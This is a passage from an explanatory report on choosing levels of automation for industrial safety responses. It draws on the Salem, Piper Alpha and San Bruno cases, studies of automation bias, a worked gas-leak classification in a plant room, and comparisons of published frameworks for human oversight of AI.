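Reversibility is a reason to start the injection automatically. An unnecessary injection shuts down the plant and leaves the operator with a long and expensive clean-up, but people can remove the boron from the water. Failing to inject when it is necessary may damage the core so badly that nobody can restore it. Starting automatically means accepting some risk of the first error to reduce the risk of the second.

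A person may still be able to act in time when an automatic safety system fails. At the Salem 1 plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the automatic part of the shutdown system failed. Operators shut the reactor down by hand after 30 seconds, and the Federal Register reports no core damage or release of radioactivity. This shows that manual action can work, but we can't estimate from one success how often it would.

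The rule probably treats old and new plants differently because of cost. Reversibility cannot explain the difference, since boron is just as hard to remove from either. According to the Federal Register, the NRC's working group estimated how much each additional requirement would reduce the probability of an accident, then compared that benefit with the cost in dollars. The estimates had large uncertainties. Adding an automatic start to an existing plant generally costs more than including it in a new design, so the same reduction in risk may justify the expense in a new plant but not in an existing one.

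The rule also requires all boiling water reactors, old and new, to stop their recirculation pumps automatically when there are signs of a failed shutdown. Stopping the pumps slows the flow of water through the core, which reduces the reactor's power, and operators can restart them later. This easily reversed action is therefore automatic at every boiling water reactor, while the action that is harder to reverse is automatic only at some. This fits the argument for automating reversible actions first, although the Code of Federal Regulations does not give reversibility as a reason.

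Full automation may also add little to partial automation. For an emergency switchover in pressurised water reactors, the NRC estimated the risk to the public at 7.5 man-rem per reactor per year if operators made the switchover manually, 3.2 if it was semi-automatic and 3.0 if it was fully automatic. Man-rem is a unit for the combined radiation dose of everyone exposed. The semi-automatic version achieved about 96% of the reduction estimated for full automation. The NRC also noted that unnecessary activations would offset part of the benefit of automation.

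### The fire pumps on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires killed 167 people at Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The platform's fire pumps could start automatically and draw water from the sea. Macleod and Richardson explain in *Piper Alpha* that the crew switched the pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water. Diving was so common that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time.

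A few years earlier, a diver had survived being sucked into a pipe. Grilles now covered the intakes, but when the pumps started, the suction could still pull in anyone within five metres and cause serious injury. Because a false start and a failure to start during a fire could both do irreversible harm, reversibility alone doesn't favour either setting.

The two errors differ in how often each danger arose and how many people it threatened. Macleod and Richardson think the crew found it easier to imagine a colleague in the pipe than an unlikely fire that would endanger all 226 people on board. Other platforms kept in close contact with their divers and switched off the pumps' automatic start only while someone was working near the intakes, which was relatively rare. If divers were, for example, in the sea 60% of the time but near the intakes only 2% of the time, this narrower rule would protect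 them from the same suction and leave the platform without automatic pumps for one-thirtieth as long.

According to an article in the *Loss Prevention Bulletin* (2018), Piper Alpha's practice of keeping the pumps on manual during diving was more conservative than company policy, and a fire protection audit had recommended in 1983 that the platform end it. Vielvoye (1990), reporting on Lord Cullen's public inquiry for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, writes that the practice was unique to Piper Alpha.

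On an ordinary day, the crew could presumably have switched the pumps back to automatic easily. After the first explosion, someone would have had to start them locally, and smoke and fire kept everyone away. Before classifying an override as reversible, site managers should therefore ask whether someone could still reach the switch during an emergency that requires reversing it.

Automatic pumps might not have saved the platform, but the manual setting removed a chance of limiting the fire, though nobody can say how good that chance was. Water would not have put out the oil fires, but Macleod and Richardson think it might have cooled the structure and the pipelines enough to prevent or delay the rupture of the first gas line, which came about twenty minutes after the first explosion. They think the platform was lost once that line broke. They also note that the explosion may have damaged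 the water main or the pump controls. The Loss Prevention Bulletin describes badly corroded pipes and sprinkler heads that had been prone to blockage since at least 1984. Vielvoye reports that the inquiry concluded that scale would have blocked a substantial number of the heads.

The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, which covers machine controls, addresses both problems that led to the manual setting. According to DGUV, designers must minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function and specify which function takes priority when two could trigger conflicting responses. The standard does not cover a platform's fire pumps, but the same requirements would have been useful there. The crew had a good reason to disable the automatic start, which was to protect the divers, but their solution gave the divers priority even when no diver was near the intakes.

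## The time available and what a human check adds

On Piper Alpha, the pumps were set to manual and did not start because no one could get through the smoke to switch them on. Even a person who can reach the switch needs time to notice the alert, understand it, decide what to do and act. A human check can prevent harm only if these four steps fit into the time available.

Suppose a camera in a paint factory watches a pump that moves solvent, and reports a leak when a puddle seems to form. The operator is on the phone and sees the alert after 20 seconds. She takes 90 seconds to find the right image and rule out rainwater, 60 seconds to decide and 10 seconds to stop the pump, so the pump stops three minutes after the alert. That is soon enough if the solvent would take 15 minutes to reach a drain. If the solvent is dripping onto a hot motor and could ignite within 30 seconds, it may ignite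 while she is still checking the image.

Three minutes is also only how long she usually takes to respond. If she sometimes leaves the control room for 20 minutes, some alerts will wait that long, and those few delays may cause more harm than all the others combined.

### When approval is worth the delay

Human approval is worthwhile if the errors a person catches would cost more than the harm that the delay and the person's own mistakes add. If the machine acts alone on every alert, only the false alarms cost anything, as in the earlier threshold formula. If it waits for approval, the person stops a share c of the false alarms. She also wrongly rejects, or never answers, a share r of the real alerts. When she approves a real one, the delay adds harm D. Approval then beats automatic action if:

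(1 − p) × c × C_fa > p × [(1 − r) × D + r × C_miss]

The left side is the average saving from the false alarms she stops. The right side is the average harm from responses that come late or not at all.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 20% of the solvent pump's alerts are real. A needless shutdown costs 30,000, and an unstopped leak costs 400,000 more than a timely shutdown. The operator recognises 90% of the false alarms, wrongly dismisses 2% of the real leaks and lets a real leak do 5,000 of extra damage while she checks. On average, her check saves 21,600 per alert and costs 2,580, so the shutdown should wait for it. The pump should stop automatically if a three-minute delay would do more than about 102,000 of extra damage.

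The result also depends on how well she checks. With the original delay, requiring her approval is worthwhile if she catches more than about 11% of the false alarms. If she approves everything, she catches none of them, and the site has the delay without any benefit.

When the person needs more time than is available, D rises to the full cost of a miss. Approval can then be better than automatic action only if p is below the threshold for acting at all, meaning the alert is too weak to justify the action. At the press, where a worker reaches the tools in about two seconds, waiting for approval would save at most 198 per alert and cost about 18,800.

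Human approval also doesn't catch what the system misses. If the camera misses a leak, the operator gets no alert to approve, so she will find it only if she still looks at the pump herself.

### Ninety minutes at San Bruno

On 9 September 2010 at 6:11 pm, a 30-inch Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, California, according to *Pacific Gas & Electric Pipeline Rupture in San Bruno, CA*. The gas ignited moments later. The rupture and fire killed eight people and destroyed 37 homes. According to *Description of the September 9, 2010, San Bruno Gas Transmission Pipe Rupture*, by the state's utility regulator, CPUC, PG&E sent out a crew at 6:45 to isolate the pipe, and the crew closed the nearest upstream valve at about 7:20 and the nearest downstream valve at about 7:40.

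So 34 minutes passed before the crew set off, and carrying out the decision took another 55. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates pipeline accidents in the United States, puts the total at 95 minutes. Hall (2020), testifying for the NTSB before the California Senate, called this excessively long and said it had worsened the damage and the danger to residents and emergency crews. The NTSB listed PG&E's flawed emergency procedures and the lack of automatic or remote-control valves among the factors that made the accident more severe.

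An operator can close a remote-control valve from the control room, so nobody has to travel to it, but a person still makes the decision. An automatic valve closes without waiting for an operator when its instruments indicate a rupture, for example after a sharp fall in pressure. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet that covered the NTSB's hearings, reported testimony by PG&E officials that a remote-control valve would have let them stop the gas in 20 minutes. If they were right, PG&E could have avoided most of the delay without automating the decision.

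The argument over such valves is largely about the size of D. LAist also reported that a witness named Lee wrote a memo relying on industry research, which concluded that most of the damage from a ruptured gas line occurs in the first 30 seconds. If so, a valve that closes after 20 minutes prevents little damage, and even an automatic one may close too late. At San Bruno, however, the fire burned until the crew shut off the gas. The research may be right about the initial blast but understate the harm when a broken pipe feeds a fire among houses for an hour and a half.

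An automatic valve can also close when the pipe is intact, for instance if heavy demand on a cold day lowers the pressure. Reopening the valve is simple, but customers may have lost their heating, and technicians may have to visit them to relight their boilers safely. A person who checks the pressure readings first might prevent the unnecessary closure, and this is the benefit to set against D.

US law sets a deadline for closing pipeline valves after a rupture but lets the company choose whether a person or an automatic trip makes the decision. *Pipeline Safety* (2022), a rule from the federal pipeline regulator PHMSA, requires remote-control valves, automatic valves or an equivalent technology on most new and entirely replaced onshore pipelines at least six inches across. APGA (2022), an association of public gas utilities, explains that operators must close the valves as soon as practicable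 and within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. The 30 minutes start when someone identifies the rupture, so they do not include the time it takes to notice and understand the first signs.

Industry associations generally supported automated valves on new gas lines and significant replacements, according to comments published by the pipeline group INGAA. Using them on existing lines is more contentious. The NTSB has urged wider use of such valves for more than 50 years, according to the National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024). But the National Academies concluded that a broad requirement for existing pipelines is not currently advisable, and recommended more use of quantitative models to evaluate the risk. The American reactor rule on boron injection also treats old and new plants differently.

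### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

Gas keeps flowing through a remote-control valve until the operator closes it, whereas an automatic valve with an override stops the gas unless the operator intervenes. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their account of human involvement on this difference. They compare a person whose act is necessary for the outcome to a gate, and a person who can only correct the outcome to a switch. On the ten-step scale of automation, the person's role changes from one to the other between level 5, human approval, and level 6, human veto. This is just one more step towards automation on the scale, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the person has.

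As at the press, the difference between approval and veto matters most when the person does not respond. Suppose the operator at the solvent pump fails to answer 5% of alerts. Under approval, the pump keeps running through every unanswered leak, which costs an average of 4,000 per alert. Under veto, the pump stops after three minutes unless she cancels, and her absences cost only about 1,250, mostly from needless shutdowns. Veto is therefore better for this pump, although she may do the same thing under both whenever she is at her desk.

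A second classification sorts systems by how much the person can contribute. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from the theory of computation, in which a program may put questions to an outside source of answers. It treats the person as that source and counts only questions whose answers can change the result. The ability to halt the program does not count. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. In "endpoint action", the machine asks one question at the end, and the person's answer is the outcome. In "involved interaction", the machine and the person pass the problem back and forth.

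The two classifications cut across each other, as the solvent pump illustrates:

| Arrangement | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The pump stops only if the operator approves | Necessary | Trivial monitoring |
| The pump stops unless the operator cancels | Corrective | Trivial monitoring |
| The software offers several responses and the operator must choose | Necessary | Endpoint action |
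| The operator and the software diagnose the fault together, and she must complete the decision | Necessary | Involved interaction |

An approval button lets the operator decide whether the pump stops, but not suggest that slowing it down would be enough. Chiodo and colleagues think that trivial monitoring may be particularly prone to human failures, such as fatigue, uncritical acceptance of the machine's output or a lack of courage to halt it. They see the greatest potential for safety in involved interaction. For an industrial alarm, the delay condition limits this approach because every exchange between operator and software takes time. It suits a decision about restarting the pump better than one about stopping it.

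Chiodo and colleagues also list failures that have little to do with the person's abilities, including too little time to react, late notification and too little power to intervene. The control-room staff at San Bruno could not close any valve from their desks, so a more attentive operator could have saved only some of the first 34 minutes.

A person who is too slow to intervene can still exercise control beforehand. Baum and Laux use the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct it. Someone can still adjust its sensitivity, and adjust it again after seeing how it performs. They call this anticipatory involvement, and distinguish it from watching in real time and from reviewing logs afterwards. At the press, an engineer would set the camera's threshold and revise it after a month of false stops, but nobody would need to approve each stop.

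### How often people accept wrong advice

A person who has enough time may still fail to catch the machine's errors. People tend to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

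Research on how people use automated advice began well before current AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which students doing a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In medicine, a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera found that wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%.

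That figure comes from a newer experiment by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to do it again two weeks later with an AI's prediction in front of them. In each round, the experts judged half of the images under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned estimates that experts had previously got right at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies had found rates between 6% and 11%.

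Time pressure made these reversals worse but not more frequent. This was because the experts relied more on the AI under pressure and ended up further from the truth. Even without time pressure, the AI's number influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier judgment. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI. Other studies disagree on whether people rely more or less on automation when they are in a hurry.

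*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with West Point cadets. Participants made an identification before receiving AI advice. The study counted a case as automation bias if the participant switched answers to follow wrong advice. This happened in 9.0% of cases among the public and 3.9% among the cadets.

The operator's check at the solvent pump would still be worthwhile at rates of this size. If she would otherwise recognise 90% of the false alarms but abandoned 7% of those correct judgments because of the software, she would still catch about 84%, far above the break-even point of 11%. But these experiments measured how often people give up a judgment they have already formed. An operator who sees the alert first may never form one, and she may also have 30 other alarms on her screen. The West Point study counted only errors of commission, so it did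 not measure how often people overlook problems that the machine has missed.

Part of the explanation seems to be that people avoid extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Many approval screens also require extra effort to disagree, since the operator can approve an alert with one click but must open a form and type a reason to reject it.

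### Control rooms and floods of alarms

Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino, the Technological University Dublin and several partners studied AI advice in a more industrial setting, a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The participants, mostly chemical engineering students, had to deal with faults such as a failed pressure control on a tank.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups totalling 47 participants. Both had the plant's procedures on screen. One group also had an AI panel that showed the likely cause of the fault, sometimes before the first alarm, and the exact value to set on the controller. The group with the AI panel reacted and recovered faster, followed the operating procedure more accurately and reported a lower workload. The consequences for the plant, such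 as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

The AI group also scored lower on situational awareness, the understanding of what is happening in the plant and what will happen next, as critics of automation would expect. However, the paper is inconsistent on this point, since its abstract mentions increased situational awareness. The experiment also treated the AI's suggested values as ideal, so it can indicate how much good advice helps an operator, but not whether she would notice bad advice.

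Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people and analysed data from 87, in four groups. The first group had no special aids, the second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of these plus the AI panel. The hardest of the three scenarios was a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague in the field repaired the fault.

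In the two easier scenarios, participants with the AI panel reacted and recovered faster and performed better overall than those with on-screen procedures alone. In the flood, they acknowledged more alarms but did not make significantly fewer errors. Each group had only 21 members, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the advice seems to have helped least when the operators' workload was heaviest.

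Sorting the alarms had the opposite pattern. It made little difference in the easier scenarios, but in the flood the group with sorted alarms made fewer errors than the group without. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 if sorting had no effect. Since the researchers compared the groups on about 30 measures, this is only tentative evidence. The two papers also use the same simulator and probably some of the same participants, so they do not independently confirm each other.

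The alarm flood is probably the most relevant scenario for a site that is adding cameras. Each new detector sends alerts to people who already have alarms to answer, and a check that works with ten alerts a day may fail with 200. If each alert takes three minutes to check properly, 200 alerts take ten hours, which is longer than most shifts. The operator will have to rush or skip some of them, whatever her attitude to AI.

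### Making a check effective

Defenders of human approval can reply that these results describe badly designed checks, and some of the evidence supports them. The cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, the experienced pathologists depended less on the AI, and sorting the alarms may have reduced errors during the alarm flood. This suggests that over-reliance is not fixed, but it doesn't prove that training would have the same effect on a given operator, because the academy selects its cadets and experienced pathologists differ from beginners in more than experience.

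*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several measures. The system can require the person's own judgment before it shows the recommendation, or show a range instead of a single value. It can ask for a written reason whether the person agrees or disagrees, so that agreeing is no longer easier. Managers can keep the workload low enough for people to think, and audit a sample of agreements to check whether people actually reviewed the recommendations.

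*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests whether language models rely too much on other software, also reviews the research on people. It supports the advice to judge first, reporting that people over-rely on AI less when they decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations from the AI are less dependable. They can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the whole task alone. At the solvent pump, a close-up of the puddle lets the operator check for herself, while a paragraph about why the software suspects a leak may only sound convincing.

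A person's check is also worth more if she has evidence that the software did not use. Douer and Meyer ask what responsibility people have when all their information about an event comes through the automated system. They calculate that a person's causal contribution to the outcome is often low even when the design gives her a major function, and conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop is misleading. She may still be blamed for the outcome.

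Independent evidence can greatly change the estimated probability of a leak. Suppose a gas detector beside the solvent pump responds to 95% of the camera's true leak alarms and 5% of its false ones. If the detector responds, the probability of a leak rises from 20% to about 83%. If it does not, the probability falls to about 1.3%. Stopping the pump is worthwhile above 7%, so it is worthwhile only if the detector responds. An operator who looks at the camera's image again may learn very little, because the reflection that caused the software's error may mislead her too.

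This example also weakens the case for a human check, because a control program could combine the camera and gas detector readings in a fraction of a second, without automation bias. An operator adds most when she can get evidence that no program receives, for example by phoning the technician who has just hosed down the floor around the pump.

A site can test whether its operators catch errors by inserting recorded false alarms and recorded leaks among the normal alerts, without connecting them to the pump, and counting how often the operators reject each kind. Those counts give estimates of c and r. The approval rate in normal work cannot replace this test, because an operator who approves 99% of alerts may be careless or may have an excellent detector. Operators who know about the test may pay more attention than usual, so the results are likely to overstate their usual accuracy somewhat.

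Most of these remedies take time. If the operator has to judge the image herself, read the recommendation, phone the technician and write down a reason, her three minutes may become eight, and the delay condition has to use the longer figure. That may be acceptable for a slow leak towards a drain, but when solvent is on a hot motor, a better check only delays her response.

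## Combining the tests into a classification

A site that adds a dozen detectors may have a hundred possible responses to classify, too many for its managers to debate each one from scratch. The following procedure puts the questions about error, reversibility, time and human checks in a fixed order.

1. List every action that could follow the detection, including letting people back in afterwards.
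2. For each action, write down the harm if the system takes it wrongly and the harm if it is needed and nobody takes it.
3. Rate the harm of the wrong action as small or large, and its effects as easy or hard to undo.
4. Compare the time available with the time a person on that shift needs to respond.
5. Ask whether an independent sensor can confirm the detection.
6. Ask whether the action has legal effect.
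7. Assign a level: act alone, act with human veto, act after human approval, or inform only.

Acting alone corresponds to level 7 or higher on the ten-step scale, human veto to level 6 and human approval to level 5. At "inform only", the machine reports what it has found, and a person decides and acts.

The sixth question overrides the ratings. An action with legal consequences goes to a person even if it looks harmless and easy to undo, because someone has to be accountable for it.

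### A gas leak in a plant room

Suppose gas boilers in a factory's basement supply steam to a kettle of resin on the floor above. An infrared camera films the pipework, and an AI model searches the images for the plume of a leak. A separate gas detector on the ceiling measures the gas concentration in the air. A large leak reaches a concentration that can ignite two minutes after the first alert, but the operator in the control room needs about three minutes to check an alert. These figures, like those in the table, are invented.

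| Action | Harm if the action is wrong | Harm if it is needed and nobody takes it | Time to undo it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound the plant-room alarm | A technician walks out for nothing | The technician stays beside the leak | Seconds | 2 minutes |
| Start the extractor fan | Cold air and a little electricity | Gas builds up faster | Seconds | 2 minutes |
| Close the gas valve | The boilers go out, which costs 15,000 | Gas keeps flowing and may explode | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
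| Shut down the process by draining the kettle | The site loses a batch worth 60,000 | Resin sets in the kettle, at a total cost of 300,000 | Impossible | 45 minutes, while stored steam lasts |
| Evacuate the building | Lost work worth 2,000, and rarely an injury on the stairs | People are inside when the gas explodes | An hour, but an injury may be permanent | 15 minutes, including 6 to walk out |
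| Let people back in | Someone walks into gas | The heating comes back later | Impossible if the gas ignites | No deadline |

The team then needs a definition of "large" and "easy". Here, a large harm is one above 10,000 or a serious injury that is reasonably likely, and an effect is easy to undo if the site can reverse all of it within an hour. With those definitions, the third step gives a two-by-two grid:

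| | Effects easy to undo | Effects hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Small harm if the action is wrong** | Act alone: alarm, fan | Act with human veto: evacuation |
| **Large harm if the action is wrong** | Act with human veto: gas valve | Act after human approval, or inform only: draining the kettle, re-entry |

The alarm and the fan can start on a weak signal from either sensor. The fan belongs in that cell only if its motor can't produce a spark, because an ordinary motor might ignite the gas the fan is meant to remove. Starting a fan with an ordinary motor would need a different level.

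The operator can have a veto over evacuation because there is time for one. If the operator has four minutes to cancel and people need six to walk out, the building is empty after ten of the available fifteen minutes. The operator may know something the software doesn't, such as that a contractor is testing the ceiling detector with bottled gas. If the camera and the detector both indicate a leak, a test becomes an unlikely explanation, so this independent confirmation moves the action up one level and the evacuation can start without the four-minute wait.

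Draining the kettle can wait for approval. The boilers take 20 minutes to relight and the steam lasts 45, so the operator has time to check for a leak, and waiting keeps open the chance of saving the batch. By the cost threshold, draining is worthwhile if a leak is more than 20% likely when that time runs out. The site also has to decide what happens if nobody answers the approval request. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a cloud provider's guidance on AI agents, recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. At the kettle, an unanswered request might go to the shift manager after 20 minutes.

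Re-entry is classified as "inform only" because the decision isn't urgent, a wrong one could kill someone, and the person who declares the room safe takes on a legal responsibility. The software can display the readings, but a competent person should measure the air with a separate instrument before deciding.

### When the grid is not enough

The grid gives the wrong answer for the gas valve. It suggests a veto because shutting off every boiler is expensive but easy to reverse. A one-minute veto would fit into the two minutes available, but the operator needs three minutes to check the alert, so any cancellation would be a guess, and a wrong guess would leave the gas flowing.

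The grid fails here because it rates only the harm of acting wrongly. Failing to close the valve could cause severe, irreversible harm within two minutes, too little time for a human check. The valve therefore has to close automatically, which makes its closure a safety function.

In this room, the function could consist of the ceiling detector, a relay and a valve that a spring closes if the power fails. Engineers can estimate how dependable such a chain is. If the valve sticks once in 50 years on average and technicians test it every year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the chance that it is stuck when a leak starts is about 1%. Monthly tests reduce that to about 0.08%. The same calculation would be hard for the camera's model, because how often it misses a leak depends on steam, lighting and objects blocking its view of the pipes.

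The camera can still help by closing the valve, but it must never be able to delay the closure or hold the valve open. Suppose the camera detects 90% of leaks and the ceiling detector 95%, and that they fail independently. If either can close the valve, the pair misses 0.5% of leaks. If both have to agree, it misses 14.5%, nearly three times as many as the ceiling detector alone. Requiring confirmation makes sense for actions that do harm when they are wrong, but at the valve it would let more leaks continue.

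Sometimes even a proven function is not good enough. The gas might reach a dangerous concentration before any valve could close, or the automatic response could itself kill people, as carbon dioxide can in an occupied room. The site should then remove the hazard, for example by moving the boilers into an open-sided shelter where gas disperses or replacing them with electric ones. CISA and its partner agencies likewise advise operators to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before turning to AI.

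The site must enforce every level through wiring and access rights, because a model may fail to follow an instruction but cannot open a valve it isn't connected to. AWS similarly recommends checking each action at a gateway before an agent can execute it.

### How published schemes would treat the valve

Several organisations have published methods for deciding how much to leave to AI, mostly for office work and software. These methods give different answers for the gas valve, largely because they use different criteria.

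*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) presents 18 criteria, drawn up at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, for sorting tasks into automation, augmentation (the AI advises and a person decides) and collaboration (the two work back and forth). They cover the complexity of the task, its effects on the worker and the reasons for wanting AI. High stakes count as a reason to keep a person involved. None of the criteria covers whether people can undo a mistake or how long they have to prevent one, so the high stakes count against letting the valve close automatically, even though a person would be too slow.

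*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from the business research centre MIT CISR, comes closer to the right answer. It sorts decisions by risk, which includes reversibility, and by ambiguity, which depends on how clearly the data determine the answer. A gas reading above a fixed limit leaves little to interpret, so closing the valve is a low-ambiguity, high-risk decision, which MIT CISR calls consequential. The machine may make such decisions within strict limits, while people monitor it, handle exceptions and appoint someone who owns the risk. The centre's example is the telecommunications company One NZ, whose AI agents can upgrade a customer's plan but must never get a price wrong. Ambiguity is worth adding to the procedure above, because "gas above the limit" and "the pipework looks unusual" should not lead to the same action, even if an error would do the same harm in both cases.

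Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) would probably send the valve decision to a person. It lists reversibility among the factors that determine how much harm an AI agent can do, contrasting an agent that schedules meetings with one that sends emails to outsiders. It recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible, out of the ordinary or likely to create liability. It does not list the time available as a factor. Deleting a database can wait for approval, but an operator who applied the same rule to the valve would lose the two minutes. The framework was written for agents built on language models, so the omission limits where it can be used but is not a mistake.

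*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a rule for software security that uses nearly the same questions as the procedure above. Its five criteria are how much harm a wrong action would do, how reversible the action is, how the time available for a decision compares with the time a competent person needs, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important. The rule lets urgent actions run automatically if they are reversible or independently checkable, within limits set by a responsible owner and subject to a veto.

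The valve example shows why the second sensor matters under this rule. Closing the valve is urgent and reversible, so one line of Ghanem's table allows the machine to do it. But if the camera is the only sensor and the owner considers the loss of all boilers severe, another line allows the machine only to inform. The table includes no rule for which line prevails. Adding the ceiling detector as an independent check resolves the conflict because the second line no longer applies.

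Ghanem also lists decisions that always stay with people, including changing the system's requirements or limits, replacing a model, accepting the remaining risk and disabling a control. Disabling a control is easy to forget when listing the actions in a plant room. Somebody will want to switch off the gas detector during welding, and that choice may matter more than anything the detector does while it is on, as with the fire pumps on Piper Alpha.

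CISA's guidance reaches a similar result for the valve without scoring. It says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants, and it advises limiting AI's active control without a human in the loop. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A conventional trip on the ceiling detector avoids both problems because it requires no decision from a language model or an operator. The guidance suggests that staff check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses. A technician could probably smell the leak, but nobody should enter the room to check for it.

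*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), published by the bank Santander's AI laboratory, sets out a protocol for classifying jobs instead of actions. The protocol wouldn't classify the valve, but the factory could use it to decide whether it still needs the boiler operator once the valve closes by itself. In one of the paper's examples, people stay in charge of sorting incoming incidents because removing them would leave the organisation too fragile. The boiler operator might be worth keeping for the same reason, as the only person likely to notice a new noise from a pump.

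### Adding scores or passing gates

The schemes also differ in how they combine their criteria. Irons and colleagues give each answer 0, 2 or 4 points, multiply by a weight and add the results, with lower totals favouring automation. High stakes add 6 points (2 points multiplied by a weight of 3). The only task they considered suitable for automation scored 16. A high-stakes task could therefore score well below 16 if every other answer favoured automation.

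Rodríguez Arias and colleagues put each job through five gates in turn, so a good score on one can't compensate for a bad score on another. The job must have a net benefit of at least 15%, then stay within limits on loss of expertise, fragility, exposure to regulation and loss of trust. The first gate it fails determines the outcome. A final average catches jobs that pass every gate only narrowly.

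Pass-or-fail gates suit safety decisions better than summed scores, but the order of the gates matters. An automatic gas valve saves almost no wages, so it might fail the first gate and never be assessed for what would happen without it. The protocol lets a company count other benefits if it can put an audited figure on them, and avoided explosions could qualify. The plant room procedure has no such gate, and no rating in it can outweigh legal effect or lack of time.

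| Scheme | What it sorts | Reversibility | Time available | How it combines the criteria | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Tasks | No | No | Weighted sum | Trial on nine scientific tasks |
| Rodríguez Arias and colleagues | Jobs | Partly, as the cost of bringing back human oversight | No | Gates, then an average | Stylised examples |
| MIT CISR | Business decisions | As part of risk | No | Two-by-two grid | 30 interviews at nine companies |
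| IMDA | Uses and actions of AI agents | Yes | No | List of factors | Company feedback and case studies |
| Ghanem | Actions in software security | Yes | Yes | Conditions for each level | Worked examples |
| CISA | Uses of AI in industrial control | No | As a warning about delays | Principles, without a ranking | Fictional worked example |

### Where the ratings can go wrong

Two people may classify the same action differently. In the CSIRO trial, two researchers scored each task from interviews with the people who did the work. Their scores were opposite in about 20% of cases and one step apart in another 15%. If two engineers disagreed on 20% of harm ratings and 20% of reversibility ratings, and the disagreements were unrelated, they would put only 64% of actions in the same cell of the grid.

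Units help, because "undone within an hour" leaves less room for argument than "easy to undo". It also helps if the engineers rate separately and write down why they differ, since one of them may know that the relighting procedure needs a contractor. A formal scoring system does not solve this problem. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues guarantee that the same inputs lead to the same decision, but some inputs are judgments on a five-point scale, and nobody has yet measured how closely two analysts agree on them. They also warn that a company could adjust the weights until the protocol approves a decision already made to save money. Their remedy is a signed and dated record of every change, which would work equally well for the definitions of "large" and "easy" in the plant room.

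A level that was right when the decision was rated may be wrong at night or in winter. If the kettle is empty, draining it loses nothing and doesn't need approval. If the only operator leaves the control room for 20 minutes at a time, a four-minute veto over the evacuation does little more than delay it by four minutes. When technicians take the ceiling detector out of service, the camera loses its independent check and the valve loses its proven trip, so the boilers should probably be off as well. A site can write these conditions next to each level, along with the level that applies when they change.

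Slow changes are harder to notice. CISA warns that a model may become less accurate after a change in the production process, and recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional systems. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues give a decision an expiry date. In their example, a job's regulatory exposure is 0.62, the limit is 0.70 and the score is assumed to rise by 0.05 a year, a figure agreed within the laboratory. The company may automate now but has to decide again at the three-year review, when the score will have reached 0.77. A simpler rule for the plant room would be to repeat the rating every year and after any change to the boilers or the process.

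Rating actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If the alarm, fan, valve and evacuation all run automatically, nobody practises closing the valve by hand. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues measure this combined effect as the share of a process's working time that the company has automated, and give a warning at 80% unless a regulation requires human involvement somewhere in the process. That measure works poorly in an emergency. Closing the valve is the most important action but takes seconds, while checking a room before re-entry may take an hour, so automating the valve would hardly change the share.

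High confidence, even above 99%, is not enough reason to let the model act alone, because confidence is at best an estimate of how likely an error is and doesn't show whether people could reverse it. Suppose the software starts the fan 200 times a year with 60% confidence, and that this figure is accurate. It will be wrong 80 times, and the only harm will be some cold air. If it declared the room safe 200 times a year with an equally accurate confidence of 99.9%, it would send someone into gas about once every five years. The confidence score also comes from the same model and image as the decision, so steam on the lens may distort both.

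### Evidence that the schemes work

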